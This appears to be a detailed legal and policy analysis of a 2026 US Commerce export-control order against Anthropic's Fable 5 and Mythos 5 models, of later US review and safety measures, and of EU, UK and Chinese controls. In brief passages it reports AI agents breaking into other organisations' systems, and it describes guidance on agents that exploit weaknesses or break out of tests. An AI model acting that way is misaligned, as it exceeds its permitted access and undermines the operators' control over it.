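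Subsection (b)(1) then directs Commerce to control technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Commerce may do so by publishing regulations or by imposing interim controls, including by informing one person that a licence is necessary. It can therefore send such letters under § 4817, but on the natural reading only about technology that the agencies have already identified. "Interim" would then refer to the time between identification and a published rule. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) likewise described the law as effectively requiring a regular interagency process to identify technologies and add them to the controls.

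An interim control can be useful even if officials must wait months for public comments, though the government could argue otherwise. Officials can identify a category long before any particular product exists. If they had identified models with advanced cyber abilities in 2025, for example, Commerce could have sent a letter on the day Anthropic released one.

No agency appears to have done this. BIS asked for comments in 2018 on AI and machine learning as possible emerging technologies, but that request did not identify them as such. Anthropic released the models three days before the letter, which left no time for a comment period on them specifically. Commerce might have cited entry 4E091, under which BIS had listed advanced model weights in 2025. But Commerce had publicly refused to enforce that entry, and the entry did not restrict use of a hosted model.

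*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), which four members of the House sent to Lutnick on 18 June, asks whether he followed the identification process and, if not, on what basis he claimed to bypass it. It cites § 4817(b)(2)(B), but the process is in subsection (a). Kessler's answer that no interagency review was necessary may be right for an ordinary letter, but it does not resolve the problem under § 4817, because a technology comes within that section through the interagency process.

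When Commerce sets the level of control, § 4817 also requires it to consider the lists of restricted countries and the likely uses and users. The minimum control is a licence requirement for embargoed countries, and the section sets no maximum. Commerce can therefore, in principle, require a licence worldwide, though it is hard to see what part the country lists played in the June 2026 order.

### Military-intelligence users

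Under section 744.22(b) of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" of any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in certain countries. This power does not depend on identification. As it stood in May 2024, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* named Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and also covered the countries under the tightest restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea.

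BIS has to find a risk involving either a forbidden use or a forbidden user. The definition of use is narrow. It covers activities such as developing, operating or repairing listed military items in support of a military-intelligence body, so searching a hospital's network for weaknesses would not obviously qualify. The definition of user supports Commerce's case better because it includes any intelligence organisation of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU, whatever that organisation does with the model. Civilian intelligence agencies come under a different section.

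BIS must find a risk involving the named countries, but it is not expressly limited to controlling exports to those countries. An export to Britain, for example, could create an unacceptable risk if a front company there might pass the item to Chinese military intelligence. The order is therefore not unlawful merely because it applies worldwide. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis, but found no precedent for using such a finding to cover every foreign person.

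A restriction on all foreigners is hard to describe as a control on "specific exports". The letter applied the same restriction to an unidentified customer in Hong Kong and a Canadian whom Anthropic had employed for years, although the risk of diversion surely differed. If Anthropic had no reliable way to tell its users apart, as Commerce could argue, that would be a reason to demand better identity checks. It would not explain the restriction on employees, whom Anthropic could identify.

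The licensing procedure under § 744.22 also suits a suspicious shipment better than a service offered to the public. Applicants must report everything they know about the military-intelligence use or user, and BIS starts from a presumption of denial. If Anthropic had applied to restore access for a British hospital, it would have had no military-intelligence use or user to report but would still have faced that presumption.

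### From a model to an export

A file of weights probably counts as an item, because it is either software or technology, but the letter named the models themselves. According to Mayer Brown, this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

The model's category matters because § 744.22 covers software and technology, § 4817 covers only technology, and the deemed-export rule covers only technology and source code. To meet the definition of technology, information must be necessary for some item, and Commerce did not name any item for which Fable 5 was necessary. If the model is instead object code, § 744.22 could still restrict sending it abroad, but a release inside the United States would not be a deemed export.

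The letter restricted exports, transfers and releases of the models, but someone who chats with Fable 5 receives answers, not the model. Read literally, the letter might have allowed Anthropic to leave Fable 5 online and argue that it was exporting nothing. But doing so would have risked prosecution under a statute with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Lutnick also evidently meant the requirement to cover use. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his second letter, which allowed trusted partners "to access" Mythos 5.

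BIS's earlier guidance suggests that the law did not support the order. The Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because a release has to reveal the technology. BIS's three cloud opinions took a similar view of remote use, and the House passed the Remote Access Security Act on the assumption that BIS needed new authority.

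Commerce's best answer is that a foreign laboratory could use distillation to copy some of Fable 5's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, someone trains a new model on another model's answers. The Harvard Law Review compares this with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the EAR do not treat giving someone object code in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is a good one, but it helps Anthropic mainly with users inside the United States, because the EAR do treat sending object code abroad as an export.

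Commerce could also have argued that individual answers contain controlled technology. Rozenshtein thought this arguable for answers that help with cyberattacks. But to justify a ban on all access, Commerce would also have had to argue that Anthropic's filters could not keep such answers from foreigners. The letter did not identify any controlled answers or the items they would help to produce.

Whether a foreign employee's access counts as a deemed export depends on the job. An engineer who inspects unpublished weights or training code probably receives technology or source code, so Commerce had a fairly strong basis for calling that access a deemed export. A salesperson who only types questions into the model is in the same position as a customer. Applying the order to both kinds of employee could also have affected Anthropic's customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends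 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a company might make a deemed export if its internal software passed a foreign employee's request to a controlled model.

Treating access as a transfer of the model creates another difficulty for Commerce. The EAR exclude software that anyone can obtain, and the Harvard Law Review considers this exclusion a plausible defence for Anthropic. The defence fails if "obtaining" the model means getting the file, because nobody could download Fable 5. But if using the model counts as receiving it, almost anyone could receive Fable 5 by paying for a subscription. Commerce would have to define receipt broadly to find an export and narrowly to deny that Anthropic had published the model. The argument would not help Anthropic with Mythos 5, which was never open to the public.

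Commerce might have avoided some of these problems by citing § 744.6, which restricts services to foreign military intelligence even when nobody exports anything. It would still have had to explain how serving an ordinary user, such as a nurse in Manchester, could support a foreign intelligence service.

### Speed and the purposes of ECRA

Loveless, an export lawyer, gives the simplest form of the government's case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* and calls it persuasive. The argument is that export law has always covered intangible software and technology, and that a frontier model is the sort of dual-use capability the law exists to govern. If officials think a jailbreak may give foreigners dangerous cyber abilities, the argument goes, they should stop access first and settle the technical dispute afterwards.

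Some of ECRA's language supports the order. One of the statute's purposes is to keep items out of activities intended to disrupt critical infrastructure, which reasonably describes a major cyberattack. Congress also wanted a system flexible enough for new threats, and defined an export to include transmission "in any manner". A foreign intelligence service could get much of a model's practical value without possessing the weights, so an export law that covered only the weights would leave most of the model's benefits available.

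But the statute also sets limits. Commerce may use export controls only after "full consideration" of their economic impact, and only as far as necessary. Congress noted that unilateral controls work less well on items widely available abroad. This weakens the government's case if Anthropic was right that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. The system is also supposed to be transparent and predictable.

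Urgency does not explain the order's breadth very well. Commerce could have sent a letter about particular users just as quickly, or used 0Y521, as Mayer Brown suggests, to publish technical criteria that applied to every developer. Neither measure would have solved the problem that remote use may not be an export.

### What a court could review

A good argument about the statute might have failed in court, because § 4821 of ECRA exempts most export-control decisions from the judicial review rules of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Those rules normally let people challenge an agency's decision as unlawful, arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. Section 4821 also exempts most export-control decisions from the APA's rules on public notice and comment, but it does not remove the separate comment requirement in § 4817.

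Someone harmed by an order can still claim that an official acted ultra vires, meaning beyond their legal powers. This is much harder to prove than an ordinary legal error, because the official must have plainly exceeded their authority and violated a clear, specific prohibition. A court may therefore let an order stand even if it rests on a doubtful reading of the statute.

A textile company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang claimed that Commerce violated ECRA by putting it on the Entity List over alleged forced labour, which the company denied. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the refusal of a preliminary injunction (Justia, *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, 2022). The case concerned a different power, but it would make a challenge to the Anthropic order harder in the same court. Moloney (2025) describes review of Entity List decisions as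 limited and says the decisions often lack transparency.

Donohue (2026) sees courts becoming less willing to defer to the government on national security. She connects this with Loper Bright, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. But that decision rests on the APA's review provisions, and ECRA exempts Commerce from them.

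The exemption also affects what evidence the government has to produce. In a separate lawsuit over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, the government had to submit the administrative record behind its actions. The judge called that record "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Someone who challenges an export-control letter might never see the equivalent evidence.

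Constitutional claims remain possible, because courts do not assume Congress meant to bar them unless it clearly said so. Anthropic might have argued that it had no fair chance to respond before losing its right to offer the models, though courts allow the government to act quickly in emergencies. It might also have claimed retaliation, since Just Security reported speculation that the government was singling it out after the Pentagon dispute, but speculation about motives would not have proved the claim. Anthropic negotiated with Commerce and did not join the lawsuit one of its customers brought.

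### The encryption cases of the 1990s

Free speech is another possible constitutional objection. In the 1990s, the US government required licences to export strong encryption software, which included posting its source code online. Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that source code can be protected expression. It found that the rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they required official permission before speaking. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government then relaxed its rules, and no new appellate ruling replaced the opinion.

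Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course. In 2000, the Sixth Circuit held in his case that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court did not decide whether the export licensing rules were valid and sent the case back to the lower court.

The State Department let Philip Karn export a cryptography textbook but not a disk with the same source code. A district judge in Washington rejected his free-speech claim in 1996, reasoning that the government was regulating what the code could do and not the ideas in it. The appeals court later sent the case back without deciding the free-speech question.

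Hoefer writes that the debates after these suits settled that the government can control intangible code. This is settled in government practice, but the courts left the constitutional limits uncertain.

The order against Anthropic had some features that troubled the Bernstein panel, since it required official permission and Lutnick published no standard for granting it. But Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish code for other people to read, whereas Fable 5's users never saw its code. Those users would have to argue for a right to receive the model's answers, or for Anthropic's right to provide them, and the courts in the encryption cases considered neither.

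### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June (Legion LegalTech v. United States, No. 1:26-cv-02225). It asked the court to set the order aside and to issue a preliminary injunction against enforcing it. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports its argument that the order exceeded ECRA, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main statute behind US sanctions. The company's developers include Canadians working in Canada, who lost access to Fable 5. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

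The exemption in § 4821 is an obstacle to the APA claim. Legion may have a stronger argument that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which IEEPA protects from some government controls. Although the Harvard Law Review describes this protection as a limit that the EAR lack, § 4813(b) of ECRA generally forbids Commerce to control items that IEEPA protects, and § 4817 has a similar prohibition for emerging technologies. An ultra vires claim needs a specific prohibition of this kind.

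The argument could still fail. IEEPA's protection excludes some materials that the government controls under export law. Sanctions officials have also applied the protection to works that already exist, whereas a model writes its answers on request.

Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which removed the restriction the company wanted the court to set aside. Courts usually dismiss a case as moot when a ruling would no longer make a practical difference. But the government cannot always end a lawsuit by dropping the policy being challenged. In FBI v. Fikre (2024), the Supreme Court allowed a man to continue his case after officials took him off the No Fly List, because they had not shown that they would not put him back on it for the same reasons.

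Legion could argue that its case is similar. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick linking the withdrawal to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. He did not concede that he had exceeded his powers, and he warned that he might restore the requirement. The withdrawal therefore did not necessarily end the case, though it removed the need for an urgent injunction. It is unclear whether Legion has pursued the case since, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the order was legal.

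### Questions from Congress

The members of Congress asked 12 questions and requested answers by 26 June. Besides asking about the legal basis and the evidence, they wanted to know when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, whether the company had a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether other developers had received such letters or should expect them. It is unclear whether Lutnick replied in writing.

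At the July hearing, Kessler said the letter rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", but he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assesses models. He gave no test results in the exchanges that S&P Global reported. He also said companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the voluntary review process. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

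### How well the law supports each step

| Step in the order | Legal support |
|---|---|
| Imposing a licence requirement by private letter | Strong |
| Controlling intangible software and technology | Strong |
| Using § 4817 without first identifying the technology | Weak, because the text ties controls to identification |
| Using § 744.22 against every foreign person | Novel, though the text does not clearly forbid it |
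| Treating a foreign employee's access to weights as a deemed export | Fairly strong if weights are technology |
| Treating use of a hosted model as an export or release | Novel, and contrary to BIS's earlier guidance |

No court has decided whether the order's novel steps are lawful. Commerce could probably have required a licence to send the weights abroad, and perhaps to let foreign employees study them. But Anthropic shut the models down because the order also covered ordinary use, and the legal support for that was much weaker. Commerce might still have won in court, because courts can review little of an export-control decision.

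## Government review before release and other security measures

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, President Trump told several agencies in Executive Order 14409 to design a voluntary government review of the most capable models before release. The government has since made an informal request to OpenAI and obtained a joint pledge from six large companies, while the Defense Department has been in a separate dispute with Anthropic. Most of these measures do not legally bind AI companies, but companies respond to them knowing that Commerce can restrict a model by letter.

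### The government's testers

Government testing of unreleased models predates the June order. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, every major American developer of frontier models now takes part.

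By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards or none, and experts from other agencies can join the tests, in classified settings if necessary. Testing these versions shows what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. CAISI has to test the safeguards separately to find out how hard they are to get past, which was the main dispute over Fable 5.

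CAISI cannot make a developer hand over a model or delay a release, and in May it still had no permanent basis in statute. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. CAISI's director lost his job in April within days of starting, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor resigned after a few months.

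By November 2026, CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings, while others think the move could bring it more money and attention. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, so outsiders have little chance to check claims about its work, such as Anthropic's report that CAISI researchers thought highly of Fable 5's safeguards.

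### The order of 2 June

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a four-step review. First, agencies develop classified tests for advanced cyber capabilities and choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether a model crosses that threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Finally, the developer and the government choose those partners together.

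The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. The order sets no length for the partner stage. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

The partner stage is meant to give defenders a head start. If a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, banks and utilities can use it to repair their systems before attackers get a similar one. The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and distribute the repairs, and directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models. An export restriction can instead deprive defenders of these models, as it did in June, when everyone lost access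 to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The order has a narrower scope than CAISI's testing, which also covers biological and chemical risks. The NSA's benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not be designated a covered model. Designation also has no automatic consequences. The order does not specify which safeguards a covered model needs or what test result should stop a release.

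There is a good argument for keeping the tests themselves secret, since developers could train their models on published questions and a detailed cyber test might teach attackers something. But the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, and that the public gets no chance to comment on it. Foreign developers may also hesitate to give an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

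Section 3(c) states that the order is not intended to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the letter requiring a licence.

The letter did not violate the order. The disclaimer covers only what section 3 authorises, and another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including Commerce's export controls. Anthropic could not have sued under the disclaimer, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. Still, a developer who read section 3(c) on 2 June could reasonably have thought that the administration had decided against licensing frontier models.

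The timing also weakens the officials' complaint that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order. Anthropic could have given officials more access or waited longer, but it had no finished procedure to follow when it released the models on 9 June. The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, a White House official said the AI framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Officials went over it the next day with companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and did not plan to publish it. The companies had sent back edits to a draft but could not scan or photograph the final version at the meeting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the companies were essentially relying on memory.

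Most public information about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings. They told Axios in August that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not make clear what either term means. This is vaguer than the order, which called for a threshold based on measured cyber capabilities. One source said that under this definition, the government trusts companies to know when they are making a new frontier model.

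During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version. Late testing makes the results more accurate, since further training can change what a model does. But it leaves the developer less time to fix a serious problem, and makes a delay more expensive because customers and staff may already be preparing for the launch.

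The framework does not cover open models. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering whether to include them.

The White House does not appear to have published a list of participating companies. Attending the August meeting did not commit a company to submitting its models, and uninvited companies may find it hard to join. According to Semafor, people in the industry worried that these companies would stay out because they knew too little about the process. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. That week, sources told Axios they still didn't know how to begin a review, who would examine the models or how to tell which ones were covered. The White House said it was still working with the industry to put the framework into practice.

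Critics who otherwise want different things have objected to the secrecy. Fortune (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours lighter regulation, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Nolan (2026) quotes Representative Lori Trahan as saying that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". She is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would create a civilian-led system.

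The critics have the better argument about the procedure. Officials have good reasons to keep test questions secret, but those reasons do not apply to the name of the office a developer should contact, the length of the review or the kinds of models it covers. Publishing those details would also help smaller companies decide whether to take part.

### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June 2026, before the framework existed. At the government's request, it first limited the model to a group of partners and shared their names with the government. This closely resembled the partner stage in Trump's order, but it came from a request to one company.

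The request was legally voluntary. The order sets no penalty for developers who refuse to take part, and the legal case for treating use of a hosted model as an export is weak. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to agree, since AI companies run trusted-access programmes for some of their strongest models without any official request. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all welcomed the June order, according to Fortune (2026).

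In practice, a company may find it hard to refuse the voluntary review. By the end of June, every developer had seen how Commerce's letter affected Anthropic, and the head of BIS linked such letters to the review in his July testimony. A company that sued over such an order might lose even if the order was illegal. Companies also face milder pressures. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) warns that those that stay out of the framework could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

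A rough calculation shows why the threat of an export order matters. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer loses 30 days of public sales if it agrees to a limited release, and faces a 25% chance of an order stopping all sales if it refuses. The expected loss from refusing is then a quarter of the shutdown's length, which exceeds 30 days if the shutdown lasts longer than 120 days. The controls on Anthropic lasted only 18 days, so by this measure a developer would have lost fewer days of sales by refusing, even if an order had been certain.

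Nobody knew on 12 June how long the controls would last, and an abrupt shutdown also hurts customers who have already built products on a model. A developer deciding whether to agree to a request has to consider a shutdown of unknown length, so even a small chance of an order can mean a large expected loss.

The few companies whose models might alarm officials therefore have little real choice about such requests, even though they are formally voluntary. Smaller developers face much less pressure to agree. Officials benefit because they do not have to defend a formal decision, but other companies cannot learn from the case what the government objects to. A company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge in court, even if it agreed because it feared one.

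### The supply-chain-risk designation

In March 2026, three months before Commerce restricted Anthropic's models, the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk because it refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware. This was nearly the opposite of Commerce's reason. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth outlined a six-month period for the government to stop using Anthropic's products.

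Supply-chain risk designations fall under procurement law, which governs what the government buys. Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the Defense Department can exclude a supplier from contracts for sensitive systems because of the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert those systems. The department must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. 41 U.S.C. § 4713 gives the heads of federal agencies a similar power. Neither statute lets the government stop a company from selling to private customers who are not working on government contracts.

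The designation fits the facts awkwardly. These powers suit cases where a foreign government might hide a flaw in a router or use a supplier to steal data, whereas Anthropic had openly told its customer which uses it would not support. The department could argue that the military cannot depend on a supplier whose restrictions might stop a system from working during an operation. That is a sensible reason to buy a different model or negotiate a different contract, but weaker evidence that an adversary might sabotage the product.

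A federal judge called the designation "Orwellian", and two lawsuits over it were unresolved in early May 2026. The federal court in Northern California has considered both sides' requests for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

The Defense Department penalised Anthropic for limiting what a customer could do with its models, whereas Commerce penalised it for giving access to too many people. These positions are compatible if the government wants full use of the strongest models itself while denying them to foreign rivals. But a company cannot satisfy both departments just by making its safety policy stricter or looser overall. The government's practice was also inconsistent. On 26 June, Commerce allowed some organisations, including government agencies, to use Mythos 5 again, during the six months in which the government was supposed to be phasing out Anthropic's products.

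### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft did not sign, although it has a testing agreement with CAISI. By then, several AI companies had disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page accord commits each company to four layers of protection. The company monitors its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and tries to prevent them from gaining unintended access to other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor also assesses the controls, and an independent board committee oversees both the team and the auditor.

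The accord includes no threshold for dangerous abilities and no power to delay a release. It suggests only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". Trump called the approach "self-policing", and by 8 November the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises. The outside auditor may be the most useful part, but auditors need access to a company's models and records. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit what independent evaluators see or stop working with them.

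The commitments may still have an indirect legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can act against companies that deceive customers. The FTC could perhaps treat a company's false public claim to have an independent auditor as deceptive. The accord also creates a legal risk for participating companies. They promised to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

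### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) names the force's other leaders as the chairman of the FTC, the Defense Department's head of research and engineering, and the director of the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Hegseth, whose department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, is reportedly also a member.

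The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around the start of February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. It apparently cannot itself require tests or stop a release, but its members can use the powers of their own agencies, and its recommendations could lead to new rules. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the Force's charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Anthropic promised some of this when Commerce lifted its controls, so a law could make part of Anthropic's settlement binding on all developers.

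At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force adopted its charter and commissioned a study of risks from the President's science advisers. The study covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models. The conservative news site RedState reports in *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) that Clayton said the members had also agreed on a "protocol and path" for implementing the accord, but it gives no details of the protocol.

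On 16 October, CAISSI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published the government's most specific guidance so far, ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Under these practices, developers should assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses, be able to shut them down quickly, and notify the government of incidents.

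National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the guidance concerns agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take, in ways that compromise their operator's controls. Under the guidance, actions caused by an attacker count as instructed, for example when the attacker hides commands in text that the agent reads. The practices would therefore be useful when an agent breaks out of a test by itself, but they do not directly address a user who deliberately bypasses a model's safeguards, which was the concern with Fable 5.

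### The measures compared

| Measure | Legal force | Trigger | Who decides | What is public | How a company can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing | Voluntary agreements | A developer shares a model | CAISI and the developer | The agreements' existence; CAISI has stopped publishing research | Decline or renegotiate |
| Review under the June order | None on developers | Under the order, a classified cyber threshold; under the framework, reportedly a vaguer definition | The NSA director designates models; developers choose whether to take part | The order, but not the tests or the framework | Decline to take part; the order creates no enforceable rights |
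| Request about GPT-5.6 | No formal order | A government request | OpenAI, under possible pressure | The limited release and the request | Refuse, and risk a formal order |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | Binding on government purchasing | A finding that an adversary could subvert a system | The Defense Department | The designation and parts of the court record | Sue, as Anthropic did |
| White House accord | None directly; false public claims could break other laws | A company signs | Each company, its board and its auditor | The companies' commitments, but no plan for monitoring them | Decline to sign |
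| Super Intelligence Force | None of its own over companies | The President's instructions | Clayton leads; Trump receives the report | Its leaders, its deadline and reported parts of its charter | Lobby it, or challenge any later action by an agency |

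## Controls outside the United States and openly released models

Neither the European Union nor Britain appears to have an export rule written for AI models. China proposed one in October 2026 that would cover model weights but not hosted models. None of these regimes does much to restrict weights that a developer has already published.

### European and British law

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) covers software and technology as well as goods. Sending software electronically to someone outside the EU, or making it available to them in electronic form, counts as an export. A company in Munich therefore needs a licence to let a customer in Brazil download a listed program from its server.

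A user in Brazil who only chats with a model hosted in Munich never receives the program, so on the natural reading the developer has not made it available to her. But "making available" is more open to dispute than the American definition of a release, and the national authorities that issue licences could interpret the phrase differently.

The question matters little at the moment, because the EU's control list has no entry for AI models or their weights, even after the EU added quantum computers and some advanced chips in late 2025. A national authority can still require a licence for an unlisted item by informing the exporter that the item may be meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. This power resembles BIS's "is informed" letters. Member states can also impose their own controls for reasons of public security.

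Britain kept an older version of the EU rules when it left the EU and has changed its control list separately since. It also controls electronic transfers of listed software and technology. In 2024 it added national controls on quantum and semiconductor technology, but none on AI models. British guidance on cloud storage is based mainly on the location of the intended recipients, not the server.

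Neither regime has a general deemed-export rule like the American one. A French company that explains a listed process to an Indian engineer living in Lyon has usually not exported anything, although both regimes restrict some help with weapons programmes. A European order like the June one against Anthropic would therefore have had no obvious legal basis for excluding foreign nationals who live in Europe.

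### China's catalogue

China's Ministry of Commerce keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Beijing added algorithms in 2020, after Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless its American business was sold to a US buyer. The new entries covered technology for recommending content to individual users, so TikTok's owner, ByteDance, could not sell its recommendation algorithm abroad without Beijing's permission.

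On 16 October 2026, the ministry proposed 40 more entries, 23 of them on AI. According to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), six of the AI entries would prohibit exports and 17 would restrict them. The ministry would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code, and would restrict exports of vulnerability-finding technology, which defenders also use. It would also prohibit exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. Exporting models trained on the less sensitive "important data" would require a licence, with some exceptions.

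Another entry covers the core technology of the largest models, including weights, source code and training methods. The law firm reads it as applying to any model that meets at least one of three tests: at least 10^26 training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranking among the world's leading models. On this reading, the Chinese model Kimi K3 would qualify by size alone. The Straits Times, however, reports that the size and ranking tests apply to models trained on important data. The law firm's reading seems more likely to be right, because the firm describes a separate entry for important data with its own exceptions.

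The compute threshold is the same as in 4E091, the control on model weights that BIS never enforced, and it would presumably become outdated in the same way. The ranking test would adjust as models improve, but a developer could gain or lose a licence requirement because a competitor released a better model.

China's proposal is clearer than US law about remote access. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying that serving foreign customers through an app, a website or an API would not count as exporting the model. Installing a restricted model abroad would count, though a company that installed it on its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. BIS made roughly the same distinction in 2014, but the Commerce Department abandoned it when restricting Anthropic.

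The ministry also proposes automatic licences for open-source releases and would exempt technology that is already public. This is milder than some observers expected. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported talks between officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about limiting foreign access. Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access* adds that officials discussed extending the limits to models that anyone can download.

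The new entries were still a draft in mid-November, but one part of the announcement took effect immediately. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that companies must now register before they sell any of the 40 technologies abroad, license them for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control. The requirement also covers deals already under way. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for such a registration scheme in earlier revisions of the catalogue and suggests that officials want better data before they decide what to license.

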